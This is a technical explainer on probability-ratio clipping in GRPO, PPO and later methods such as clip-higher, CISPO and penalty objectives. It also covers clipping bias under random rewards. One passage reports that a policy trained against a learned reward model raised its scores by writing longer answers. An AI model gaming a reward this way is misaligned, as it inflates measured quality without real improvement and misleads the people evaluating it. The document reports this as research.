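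The longest answers usually come from the hardest problems. In asynchronous training, they also tend to be the most out of date because they take the longest to generate. Microsoft AI lowered the learning rate from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 9 × 10⁻⁷ at greater lengths to compensate. Correct answers to hard problems get the largest advantages in GRPO, and their ratios have also had the most time to drift.

Ratios can also start away from 1 because the generating software and the training software calculate probabilities differently. Microsoft AI samples only from the most likely tokens, which together hold 97% of the probability, so the sampler's probabilities are up to about 3% higher than the full model's. If training used the full model's probabilities, ratios would start between 0.97 and 1 even with no delay. That gap is far too small to trigger the clip by itself, but Microsoft AI found that continuing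 to train through the excluded tokens made runs diverge within a few steps. Its training now excludes the same tokens as its sampler.

The recipes that allow the oldest samples also have wide clip ranges:

| Recipe | Most updates between sampling and use | Upper cap on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | 0 | never reached |
| Liu and Chen's GRPO runs | 3 | 1.2 |
| GrepSeek | 7 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, first stage | 15 | 11 |
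| Microsoft AI | 40 | 2.5 to 5 |

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.1 when the model wrote the answer, and other updates have since raised it to 0.13, so its ratio r is 1.3. With a cap of 1.2, the token adds nothing to the gradient, even if its advantage is 50. Microsoft AI's range leaves it unclipped, and the factor r makes its gradient 30% larger relative to ∇log π than at the start, when r was 1.

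In Liu and Chen's runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, only 0.215% of tokens had ratios above 1.2, which suggests that few tokens reach even a narrow cap. Some of those may have been penalized tokens, which are not clipped at the upper limit. The robots' figure of 30% is much higher, but it counts ratios on both sides of the range, and the policies and learning rates also differ. One small model is weak evidence about training at the largest scale. Still, if the figure is typical, reinforcement in language models keeps following the advantage mainly because most tokens never get near the cap, and less because some move past it.

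### Training without the clip

If the clip rarely acts, removing it should change little. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* with three small models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. They trained each on 1,800 grade-school math problems from GSM8K, with 8 answers per problem and a reward of 1 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the right format. One version used GRPO, and the other kept GRPO's advantages and KL penalty but dropped the ratio and the clip, which leaves the plain policy gradient.

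They then tested the models on nine benchmarks: five of mathematics in English, two of mathematics in Chinese and two of science and technical subjects. Average accuracy in percent, with GRPO first and the version without the ratio or clip second, was:

| Model | English mathematics | Chinese mathematics | Science and technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 25.6 → 26.5 | 51.4 → 55.1 | 31.3 → 34.3 |
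| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 37.3 → 38.3 | 65.7 → 69.3 | 45.7 → 50.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 20.1 → 20.2 | 30.1 → 26.6 | 24.9 → 22.5 |

The simpler version did better in 17 of the 27 comparisons, did worse in 9 and tied in 1. Carrino and colleagues conclude that PPO-style constraints are unnecessary for this kind of training. The evidence that dropping them improves results is weaker. If neither method were better and the comparisons were independent, the simpler one would still do at least this well about 8% of the time. Comparisons that share a model are not independent, which weakens the evidence further. All of the advantage comes from the two Qwen models; on Llama the simpler version won four comparisons and lost four.

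The experiment is also hard to interpret because the paper's list of GRPO settings gives neither ε nor the number of updates per batch. If GRPO took one update per batch, its ratios were all 1 and its gradient was identical to the simpler version's, so the differences in the table are noise between runs of the same algorithm. If it took several, the experiment does test clipping, though only on small models that were already competent at the task.

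Removing the baseline mattered much more. When Carrino and colleagues also replaced the advantages with raw rewards, the larger Qwen model's average on English mathematics fell to 30.9%, below the 32.8% it had scored before training. Raw rewards are never negative here, so training raises the probability of the tokens in every answer that earns any reward, including wrong answers in the right format.

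Fontana and colleagues also suggest that clipping may be dispensable, because GRPO converges when it uses each batch for only one update. The inference works for that setting, where clipping has no batch reuse to make safe. But convergence there is little evidence about a recipe that takes 16 steps, or one that accepts samples 40 updates old.

### Where a leaky cap still limits reinforcement

In defence of the cap, an imperfect limit can still weaken the link between advantage and reinforcement. The worked example supports this for training that makes several passes over a batch. With an advantage of 5, the ratio reached 1.22 with clipping and 3.82 without it. Momentum would let the ratio rise further, and other samples could move it in either direction, but clipping prevented most of the rise in the example.

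Even in single-pass training, clipping can cap an action's total reinforcement when the same behaviour recurs across the batch. Suppose five minibatches each contain one sample of the same action in the same context, always with an old probability of 0.1. The calculation is identical to taking five steps on one sample, even though no sample is used twice. With an advantage of 5, the first minibatch takes the ratio to 1.22 and the other four contribute nothing. With an advantage of 1, all five contribute and the ratio ends at 1.24. Each sample's reinforcement is still either zero or proportional to its advantage, but the total for the action hardly depends on the advantage.

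Exact repeats like this are rare in long answers, where the preceding text soon differs. Similar contexts can have much the same effect, because the network processes them with largely the same parameters. A habit that appears in most answers, such as opening with a restatement of the question, gets updates from every minibatch and is most likely to reach the cap. A move that appears once in thousands of answers gets one update, in proportion to its advantage, unless updates from unrelated samples have already moved its probability ratio outside the clipping range.

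## How clip-higher and later methods move or remove the cap

At ε = 0.2, clipping lets a rewarded token with a probability of 0.01 rise only to 0.012. It never restrains a token at 0.9, because the cap would be 1.08 and a probability cannot exceed 1. *DAPO*, a March 2025 paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used these two examples to argue that clipping favours tokens that are already likely over rare ones. Its remedy, clip-higher, raises the upper limit of the clip range and leaves the lower limit unchanged. Some later methods remove the cap.

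### Raising the upper limit

DAPO first used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-32B, a base model (pretrained but not tuned further), on mathematics. The trained model scored 30% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's own training run on the same base model. Entropy fell quickly during training, and the model's answers to some questions became nearly identical. The tokens that reached the upper clipping limit had a mean probability below 0.2.

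That measurement supports the claim that the cap mostly affects rare tokens, but it doesn't show that the model would do better if their probabilities could rise further. Any limit on the ratio will mostly affect rare tokens, because a change in a token's logit moves log π in proportion to 1 − π. The same change moves the log-probability of a token with probability 0.01 more than three times as far as that of a token with probability 0.7.

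DAPO keeps ε_low at 0.2 but sets ε_high to 0.28, so the clipping range is 0.8 to 1.28. A token with probability 0.01 can then reach 0.0128 in one batch, rather than 0.012. The change in one batch is small, but it compounds. If every batch raised the token's probability exactly to its cap, going from 0.01 to 0.5 would take 16 batches with a limit of 1.28, compared with 22 with a limit of 1.2.

Early in that climb, sampling may be a bigger obstacle than clipping, because training can reinforce a token only if a sampled answer contains it. DAPO samples 16 answers per question, so an opening token with a probability of 0.01 begins at least one answer in only 15% of these groups.

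The higher limit also reverses the original range's downward drift. If a token's probability rises to its upper cap in one batch and falls to its lower cap in the next, it now ends up 2.4% above where it began, instead of 4% below.

The researchers left the lower side alone because they thought a larger ε_low would push rare tokens' probabilities to 0 and shrink the range of answers the model can produce. "To 0" overstates the effect of a modest increase. With ε_low at 0.28, a token whose probability falls to the lower cap in every batch takes 8 batches to drop from 0.01 to below 0.001, compared with 11 at 0.2. But the worry is reasonable, because a token that has become too rare to sample can't earn a reward, so training may never correct a mistaken fall. A mistaken rise is easier to correct because the token is sampled more often.

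The evidence that clip-higher improved DAPO's results is thin. The paper adds its techniques one at a time, and the AIME score climbs from 30 to 50:

| Technique added | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 30 |
| Ignoring answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Clip-higher | 38 |
| A graded penalty for very long answers | 41 |
| Equal weight for every token | 42 |
| Dropping questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50 |

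Clip-higher accounts for 2 of the 20 points, or about 0.6 of a problem. The researchers averaged 32 attempts at each problem, which removes most of the noise from sampling answers but none of the variation between training runs. Clip-higher had a much clearer effect on entropy, which no longer collapsed.

### Tests of each side of the range

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *BAPO*, moved the two limits separately. Raising the upper one improved accuracy and counteracted the fall in entropy. Loosening the lower one reduced accuracy and made entropy fall faster. They explain both results with an approximate formula for one update:

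change in entropy ≈ −η · Cov( log π, A · X )

Here η is the learning rate, Cov is the covariance across tokens, and X is 1 for a token that still has its gradient and 0 for one past its cap. Entropy falls when training reinforces likely tokens or penalizes unlikely ones, and rises when training reinforces unlikely tokens. Ratios far from 1 belong mostly to unlikely tokens, so the upper limit mostly blocks updates that would raise entropy, and the lower limit mostly blocks updates that would reduce it.

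Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, ran a fuller comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO's problems with four updates per batch and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Setting | Clip range | Entropy | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.018 | 44.99% | 71.26% |
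| Clip-higher | 0.8 to 1.28 | 0.539 | 43.96% | 73.80% |
| Clip-lower | 0.72 to 1.2 | 0.016 | 43.90% | 67.78% |
| Clip-tighter | 0.88 to 1.2 | 0.047 | 42.22% | 69.37% |
| Clip-free | none | 0.067 | 44.95% | 71.97% |

The entropy column fits the formula. Raising the ceiling increased entropy thirtyfold, lowering the floor reduced it slightly, and raising the floor increased it. The clip-free run removed both limits, and its entropy ended far below that of clip-higher. Presumably, letting penalized tokens fall further offset most of the effect of letting rewarded tokens rise further.

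Clip-higher raised entropy, but its average accuracy was a point lower than the default's. It solved more problems at least once in 64 attempts, as one would expect from more varied answers. But it did worse on programming, which was not part of the training, scoring 5.9% on one coding benchmark against 12.4% for the default. The table has one score per setting, so differences of a point may be chance.

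The clip-free row is the most direct test of whether the cap matters. Removing the clip changed average accuracy by 0.04 points, and training remained stable. Jin and colleagues limit their conclusion to training with few updates per batch, which is reasonable because more updates give the ratios more chances to leave the clipping range.

They also tried setting the gradient of a small random subset of rewarded tokens to zero. Entropy ended at 0.058, higher than the default's 0.018, and average accuracy was 44.88%. Removing some reinforcement therefore doesn't by itself cause entropy collapse. The effect depends on which tokens lose reinforcement, and a ratio cap mostly takes it from rare ones.

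Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared common training tricks in *Part I* and found that the benefit of clip-higher depends on the starting model. They trained base and aligned versions of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters (the aligned versions had already had further training after pretraining). Clip-higher slowed the fall in entropy and improved accuracy on the aligned models, but on the base models it hardly changed entropy and sometimes lowered accuracy. Clipping affected only about 0.3% of the base models' tokens, so moving the limit could not have changed many updates directly.

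Liu and colleagues tested upper limits from 1.2 to 1.32. The 4-billion-parameter model did best at 1.32 and the 8-billion one at 1.28. They suggest a possible "scaling law" for the smaller model, but a trend over a few settings of one model is too little evidence for a law. The results are still a reason not to treat an ε_high of 0.28 as a constant. Liu and colleagues note that most projects copy that value from DAPO. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (Zheng, Xing and colleagues, 2025), for example, pairs it with an ε_low of 0.22.

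The strongest support for clip-higher comes from *CE-GPPO* (2025), which uses it as a baseline for another method. The researchers trained two models that had already learned to produce long chains of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. With ε_high at 0.28 instead of 0.2, the average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 49.1% to 52.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 60.5% to 64.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

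These tests suggest that clip-higher helps models that can already reason but does little for the accuracy of base models. DAPO's two-point gain on a base model is a weak exception. But the starting model can't fully explain the results, because Jin and colleagues also used a base model, and its entropy responded strongly to clip-higher.

Xi and colleagues then made both limits adaptive. Before each update, their method raises the limits in small steps until rewarded tokens contribute a set share of the objective. Raising the upper limit includes more rewarded tokens, while raising the lower limit excludes more penalized ones. A token's cap therefore depends on the rest of the batch. Their formula implies that larger positive advantages can lower the cap, because rewarded tokens reach the required share sooner and the search stops earlier.

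### Keeping a gradient past the range

Clip-higher raises the cap but doesn't change how it works. Once a rewarded token's probability ratio passes 1.28, its own sample contributes no gradient, however large the advantage. Other methods change what happens beyond the limit. They can be compared by whether a larger advantage still raises a token's probability after its ratio has left the range.

Under CISPO (clipped importance sampling policy optimization), a token still contributes to the update after its ratio passes the cap. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model, introduced the method after GRPO failed to produce long reasoning in early experiments. The MiniMax researchers traced the problem to words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. The base model gave these words low probabilities. The first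 update on a batch pushed their ratios past the cap, so they contributed nothing to later updates on that batch.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern. With a limit of 1.2, clipping most often removed connectives such as "therefore", "if" and "but" from the update. At 1.28, it removed fewer words, mainly common ones such as "is" and "the".

MiniMax tried a higher limit but found it less effective with its 16 rounds of updates on each batch. DAPO also used 16, so the number of updates can't explain why their results differ. MiniMax reports that the clipping problem was especially severe with its model's architecture, which replaces most of the standard attention layers with a kind that needs less compute.

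CISPO clips the weight on the gradient instead of the objective. For each token, the gradient is

min( r, 1 + ε_high ) · A · ∇log π

CISPO treats the weight min(r, 1 + ε_high) as a constant, so the weight scales the gradient but is not itself differentiated. For a rewarded token below the limit, the gradient is the same as PPO's. Above the limit, PPO's gradient is zero, but CISPO's stays at (1 + ε_high) · A · ∇log π. CISPO also keeps the gradient of a penalized token whose ratio has fallen below 1 − ε, which PPO sets to zero. Its gradient is therefore proportional to the advantage at any ratio.

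Suppose CISPO's weight limit is 1.2 for the two-action policy from the earlier examples (old probability 0.1, step size 0.05). With an advantage of 1, the ratio reaches 1.24 after five steps under both PPO and CISPO. With an advantage of 5, it reaches 1.22 after the first step under both methods. It then stays there under PPO but keeps rising under CISPO, to 2.73 after five steps. It would reach 3.82 with no limit on the weight, so the limit slows the rise but does not stop it.

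When a penalized token has become much more likely, CISPO limits the weight on its gradient instead of removing the gradient as dual-clip does, so the update still pushes the token's probability down in proportion to its advantage. Lambert describes the method as a trade-off, since limiting the weights biases the gradient slightly but makes it less noisy without dropping any tokens.

In MiniMax's test, which used Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO's dataset, CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 in half as many training steps. The CISPO run also used DAPO's equal weighting of tokens, rule for dropping questions and length penalty, so the comparison with DAPO is fairly well controlled. The test also included GRPO, but that comparison is less informative because several things changed at once. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a broader comparison by Khatri and colleagues in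 2025 found that CISPO had the best asymptotic performance of recent methods, meaning the accuracy it approaches as training continues.

CE-GPPO, named in full "coordinating entropy via gradient-preserving policy optimization", keeps PPO's range but restores a scaled gradient outside it. The weight on A · ∇log π is

- β₂(1 + ε) for a rewarded token above the range,
- β₁(1 − ε) for a penalized token below the range,
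- r for every other token.

Setting both β₁ and β₂ to 0 turns CE-GPPO into PPO. The experiments used β₂ = 1, with β₁ at 0.5 or 0.75. At β₂ = 1, a rewarded token whose ratio is above the clipping range gets the same gradient as it would from CISPO with the same limit. The two methods differ for penalized tokens, because CE-GPPO, like PPO, keeps the full weight r on a penalized token that has become much more likely, however large r is.

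| Average over five mathematics benchmarks | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.2% | 60.8% |
| GRPO | 49.1% | 60.5% |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 52.4% | 64.5% |
| CE-GPPO, β₁ = 0.5 | 54.9% | 65.3% |
| CE-GPPO, β₁ = 0.75 | 54.1% | 67.5% |

*CE-GPPO* argues that blocking gradients on the upper side makes entropy collapse, and that blocking them on the lower side can make it grow out of control. This partly contradicts DAPO's case for a firm lower limit. CE-GPPO keeps applying gradients to penalized tokens after their ratio falls below 0.8, though with weights of only 0.4 or 0.6, and it scored higher on average than clip-higher. It also removes the upper cap, so the results don't show which change helped.

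GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) keeps the cap but applies it to whole answers instead of individual tokens. It computes one ratio per answer, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that clipping this ratio removes the gradient for the entire sequence. A larger advantage then has no effect on any token in the answer. Within the clipping range, a single token can change far more than GRPO would encourage. If the answer's ratio is the geometric mean of its tokens' ratios, tripling the probability of one token in a 1,000-token answer can raise the answer's ratio only to about 1.001.

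The survey also describes soft adaptive policy optimization (SAPO), which replaces the sharp cutoff of clipping with a weight that is highest at r = 1 and shrinks smoothly as the ratio moves away. A larger advantage always strengthens the update, but by less the further the ratio is from 1.

### Pulling the ratio back

The methods that drop the cap let a rewarded token keep rising. Penalty methods do the opposite and push it back down once it has gone too far. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, replace PPO's clipped term with

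f = rA − ( |A| ÷ 2ε ) · (r − 1)²

The first part rewards movement in the direction of the advantage, and the second charges for distance from the old policy. To find the best ratio for a single sample, set the derivative with respect to r to zero:

A − ( |A| ÷ ε ) · (r − 1) = 0

r − 1 = ε · A ÷ |A|

r = 1 + ε · sign(A)

The second derivative, −|A| ÷ ε, is negative, so this is a maximum. At ε = 0.2, the best ratio is 1.2 for any rewarded token and 0.8 for any penalized one, regardless of the size of the advantage.

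The size of the advantage cancels because the penalty is multiplied by |A|. Without that factor, the best ratio would be 1 + εA, which is 2 when ε = 0.2 and A = 5. Hsu and colleagues' KL penalty behaves more like the version without |A|.

The gradient changes sign once the ratio passes its best value. For a rewarded token at r = 1.4, the slope of f is −A, so an advantage of 5 pulls the ratio back five times as hard as an advantage of 1. In the two-action example with an advantage of 5, the ratio overshoots to 1.22 on the first step, falls to 1.19 on the second, and settles at 1.20, whereas PPO would have left it at 1.22.

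The size of the advantage still matters when samples disagree. If several samples contain the same token in the same context, adding up their terms and repeating the derivation gives

r = 1 + ε · ( sum of A ) ÷ ( sum of |A| )

The correct and wrong answers to 17 × 24 that opened with the same token had advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. The best ratio for that token is 1.10, and raising the positive advantage a hundredfold moves it only to 1.199. A larger positive advantage gives the correct answer more weight against the wrong one, but it can't raise the ratio past 1.2.

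Xie and colleagues also tried a version that uses only the sign of the advantage and ignores its size, −(r − 1 − ε · sign(A))². It pushes each sample's ratio towards its limit. Ratios reached the limit faster, but the policy gained less of the estimated improvement, because training no longer prioritised the samples that could contribute most to it.

Their experiments on six simulated robotics tasks address the problem Wang and colleagues had identified, that PPO's clip does not keep ratios in range. They measured the ratios' average distance from 1 in each batch and recorded the highest average during training. With a seven-layer policy network, it was between 113 and 4,019 for PPO, depending on the task, and between 0.157 and 0.194 with the penalty, always below ε = 0.2. The penalty also earned higher returns on all six tasks. With three layers, PPO earned higher returns on three of the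 six, so the advantage of a firmer limit may depend on how hard the network is to train.

In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) applied the same penalty to language models. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems and reused each batch up to 16 times. In most configurations, GRPO with ordinary clipping became unstable at about 8 passes and collapsed by 16. Training with the penalty stayed stable for longer and reached similar accuracy, although rewards rose more slowly at first. Most language-model recipes reuse their data far less.

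The same paper tested the penalty with a learned reward model, whose scores a model can raise by exploiting flaws such as a preference for long answers. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the researchers compared it with a clipped method that uses the other answers to each question as a baseline and doesn't divide by their spread:

| Measure | Before training | Clipped method | Penalty |
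|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 3.5% | 18.2% | 17.1% |
| AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length | 5.2% | 7.3% | 11.3% |
| Instruction-following accuracy (IFEval) | 59.6% | 47.0% | 55.6% |

AlpacaEval uses another language model to judge which of two answers is better. The clipped method's gains came largely from longer answers, and the model it trained lost more of its earlier ability to follow instructions. One explanation is that pulling ratios back limits how far a misleading reward can push the policy. Çağatan and colleagues also found that the penalty makes training more conservative in general, so ordinary clipping with a lower learning rate might have given some of the same benefit.

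### The methods compared, and what recipes use in 2026

The last two columns give the ratio after five steps in the two-action example, with ε = 0.2 unless the row gives another limit.

| Method | Weight on A · ∇log π for a rewarded token past the upper limit | Does a larger advantage still raise it? | Ratio, A = 1 | Ratio, A = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and GRPO | 0 | no | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| Clip-higher (1.28) | 0 | no | 1.24 | 1.54 |
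| GSPO | 0 for the whole answer | no | – | – |
| SAPO | positive but shrinking | yes, less and less | – | – |
| CISPO (weight limit 1.2) | 1.2 | yes | 1.24 | 2.73 |
| CE-GPPO (β₂ = 1) | 1.2 | yes | 1.24 | 2.73 |
| Simple and Clipping-Free Policy Optimization | negative | no, it lowers it | 1.15 | 1.20 |

With clip-higher and the larger advantage, the ratio ends at 1.54 because the first step raises it to 1.22, just inside the new limit, and the large second step then takes it past that limit.

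Recipes from 2026 handle the cap differently. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) still uses CISPO, now for agents, and sets the lower limit on the weight to zero, which has no effect because a ratio is never negative. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), which studies language models as bargaining agents, defines both GRPO with ε = 0.2 and CISPO with a weight limit of 5. The paper calls this limit a soft cap on tokens with positive advantages, but the gradient never disappears, and in the two-action example the ratio would reach 3.82, the same as with no clipping. GrepSeek keeps the original clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2.

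Microsoft AI kept a hard cap in its June 2026 recipe but lets the upper limit move:

upper limit = 1 ÷ (1 − ε) + k

Training starts with k = 0, which makes the limits reciprocals of each other, so a token's probability can rise or fall by the same factor. After each step, k goes up by a fixed amount if entropy is below a target and down by the same amount if it is above. The researchers found that this worked better than an entropy bonus. A second, much wider clip removes the gradient at extreme ratios even where PPO's min would keep it, similar to dual-clip. A token's cap therefore depends on how varied the model's outputs are at that point in training, and a larger advantage for that token doesn't raise the cap.

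In several of the year's other recipes, reward shapes the released model less directly. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* describes a pattern that began with Xiaomi's MiMo Flash v2 in January and was later adopted by DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Developers first use reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding. They then train a single student model, on answers it generates itself, to match the relevant specialist's probabilities at each token. The clipping rule used to train the specialists affects the student only through the specialists' final probabilities.

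## Whether clipping reinforces behaviour that reward does not favour

Clipping can only remove a sample's gradient, so no sample pushes a token's probability against the sign of the sample's advantage. But if clipping removes more upward pushes from some tokens than from others, their probabilities can drift for reasons unrelated to reward. This drift is hard to see in ordinary training because reward changes the same probabilities, so several research groups have trained models on random rewards.

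### Why random rewards isolate the algorithm

Suppose a coin toss, rather than a comparison with 408, decides whether each answer to 17 × 24 earns a reward of 1 or 0. A token's advantage then has nothing to do with the token, and it averages zero. The average policy gradient is therefore

E[ A · ∇log π ] = E[A] · E[ ∇log π ] = 0

where E denotes the average over all the samples and coin tosses that could have occurred. A single batch can still favour one kind of answer by luck, so an individual run wanders. But luck has no preferred direction, and a drift that recurs across many runs must come from the algorithm.

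*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of this kind. It points out that when a model is usually right, random rewards go mostly to correct answers, but so do the penalties, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The rewarded answers being mostly correct therefore can't explain any improvement. Lambert, a co-author, adds in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that only the random rewards in the study gave advantages that did not depend on what the model wrote. Rewarding only wrong answers, for example, can still favour a usable format or mostly sound reasoning.

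### The average push from clipping

Let A be +1 or −1 with equal chance, and consider a token whose ratio r other samples have already moved. Averaging the clipped gradient over the two values of A gives:

| Ratio | Gradient if A = +1 | Gradient if A = −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 − ε | r · ∇log π | 0 | +½ r · ∇log π (pushes up) |
| inside the range | r · ∇log π | −r · ∇log π | 0 |
| above 1 + ε | 0 | −r · ∇log π | −½ r · ∇log π (pushes down) |

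Shao and colleagues generalise the result by replacing ½ with the probability of a positive advantage times the average size of a positive advantage. This product is about 0.48 for GRPO with 16 answers per question and rewards assigned by coin toss. The derivation assumes that a sample's advantage is independent of its ratio. This is reasonable when training makes one pass over the batch, because only other samples have moved the ratio, but it fails when training repeats a sample, because the sample's own advantage has helped move it.

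When a token's probability ratio is outside the clipping range, the push is back towards the range on average. The token's old probability determines which edges it can cross. In Shao and colleagues' example, a token with an old probability of 0.85 cannot reach the upper edge, which is above 1, so clipping can only push its probability up, once it has fallen below 0.68. A token with an old probability of 0.02 can cross both edges, and clipping pushes its probability down if it rises above 0.024 and up if it falls below 0.016.

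Since the unlikely token also gets pushed up after a fall, this example doesn't show that it loses on balance. The two-action policy from the earlier examples does. With an old probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the first action crosses the upper edge once θ has risen by 0.205, but crosses the lower edge only once θ has fallen by 0.245. Random movements of equal size therefore reach the upper edge sooner. The factor r also makes the downward push stronger:

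| Random change in θ | Probability of the first action | Ratio | Average push on θ from each sample of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 0.130 | 1.30 | −0.57 |
| −0.3 | 0.076 | 0.76 | +0.35 |

The second action, which started with probability 0.9, stays inside its range in both cases and contributes nothing on average. On balance, clipping moves probability from the unlikely action to the likely one, although neither earns more reward than the other.

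### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with ε = 0.2, eight updates per batch and no KL penalty. Before training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, assigning rewards by coin toss raised it by 21.4, and rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

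They attribute much of the gain to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python in its answer and predicts the output because it cannot run the code. The untrained model did this in 65% of its answers. Its accuracy was 60.9% on answers with code reasoning and 28.0% on the others. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6%.

If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, that shift would have added about 10 points, roughly half the gain. Something else must have improved, and Shao and colleagues suggest less repetitive answers as one possibility. They also found that forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points before any reinforcement learning, which is evidence that code helps this model.

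An experiment to test whether clipping caused the change disabled it in three ways: deleting it from the loss, enlarging the minibatch to cover the whole batch, or shrinking the batch to a single minibatch. The last two leave one update per batch, so every ratio is 1 and nothing is clipped. Over 650 steps, only the run with clipping showed both a rise in code reasoning and a clear gain in accuracy. The average probability of the tokens in the model's answers also rose with clipping and stayed roughly level without it.

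Further runs with other random seeds weakened the contrast. Runs with the clip removed from the loss varied widely, and some reached high accuracy. Runs with one update per batch were steadier, but they took only an eighth as many gradient steps, so the model had less opportunity to change.

Another of their results fits poorly with clipping as the main cause. Training still gained 15 to 20 points when each answer had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of a reward. At that rate, only about one question in a batch of 64 has any rewarded answer. The advantages for all the other questions are zero, which leaves very few gradients for clipping to remove.

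Llama and OLMo2 models, by contrast, improved little under random rewards or got worse. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping amplifies existing habits in every model, and that this helps only if the habits are good. Most of the Llama and OLMo2 models wrote no code. A fine-tuned OLMo2 model wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of its answers without code.

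The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to future work. The version published at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, presents clipping bias as the explanation.

### Algorithms that follow the true gradient

If the drift comes from clipping, algorithms without a clip should not show it. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (*Heuristics Considered Harmful*, 2025) trained the same Qwen model with two such algorithms. RLOO is a plain policy gradient whose baseline is the average reward of the other answers to the same question. REBEL fits the change in two answers' relative log-probabilities to the difference in their rewards. With both algorithms, accuracy stayed flat under random rewards and rose only under true rewards.

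PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably under random rewards, but GRPO raised it on one random seed and lowered it on another. This only weakly supports a bias, which should change accuracy in the same direction each time. Noisier updates could also explain the changes.

The second experiment is better evidence about direction. It used a two-armed bandit, in which a policy repeatedly chooses between two options, here with equal average rewards. GRPO drifted towards whichever option the starting policy favoured, and the plain policy gradient did not. The two-action calculation above predicts this result. The drift can therefore occur without anything specific to language models or Qwen's training data.

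### The effect on entropy

Park and colleagues measured the drift through entropy, which doesn't depend on whether a model's habits happen to be good ones. For random rewards and a simplified form of the update, they show that the change in entropy at each step is approximately proportional to

p · (S_below − H) − q · (S_above − H)

p is the chance that a token drawn from the current policy has a ratio below the clip range, and q is the chance that its ratio is above the range. S_below and S_above are the average values of −log π for those tokens, a measure of how surprising they are. H is the entropy, the average of −log π over all tokens. As in Xi and colleagues' formula, tokens outside the range are mostly rare, so both brackets are usually positive. When they are, the lower clip raises entropy and the upper clip reduces it.

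The result depends on token probabilities being uneven, as they typically are in language models. When Park and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, one token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. When they started from random parameters, which made all tokens about equally likely, entropy stayed roughly constant under random rewards.

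Park and colleagues found in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models that when both clipping limits are 0.2, the upper clip has the larger effect and entropy falls. The fall in entropy is therefore more general than the gains in accuracy.

They also isolated the effect of clipping within a single update, this time with true rewards. After one ordinary update, they copied the model along with its optimizer state and remaining data, then changed only the clip settings for the next update. The table gives the change in entropy caused by switching on each clip, in thousandths:

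| Clip switched on | Other clip off | Other clip on |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | +0.54 | +0.64 |
| Upper | −1.57 | −1.48 |

Switching on both lowered entropy by 0.00094. This is the most direct evidence that clipping causes the drift, because everything else in the update was the same. The experiment also used Adam with weight decay on a real network, whereas the theory assumes a simpler optimizer and a separate set of parameters for each context.

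### The dispute over the gains in accuracy

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping reduces entropy under random rewards but dispute that clipping explains the gains. They repeated the Qwen2.5-Math-7B experiment with Shao and colleagues' settings, except that their prompt asked the model to put its final answer in a box. They did several runs with clipping and several without. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average, and at most 0.2%.

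Twelve more runs used stricter limits, six with ε at 0.15 and six with ε at 0.1. Some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones reached about 70% whatever the limit. If clipping drove the gains, a stricter limit should have changed them.

In their theoretical argument, they compare the average size of the unclipped objective for each answer with the average size of the change the upper clip makes to it. They calculate that the first is at least 17 times the second, and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. This inference has two problems.

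The comparison ignores direction. Under random rewards, the unclipped part averages zero, so its effects largely cancel, while those of a consistent bias add up. If the clip's contribution were a seventeenth of the noise and always pointed the same way, it would match the accumulated noise after about 290 answers (17²), and one of Shao and colleagues' batches contains 1,024. Real contributions won't all point the same way, but the bound doesn't exclude a bias that matters over hundreds of updates.

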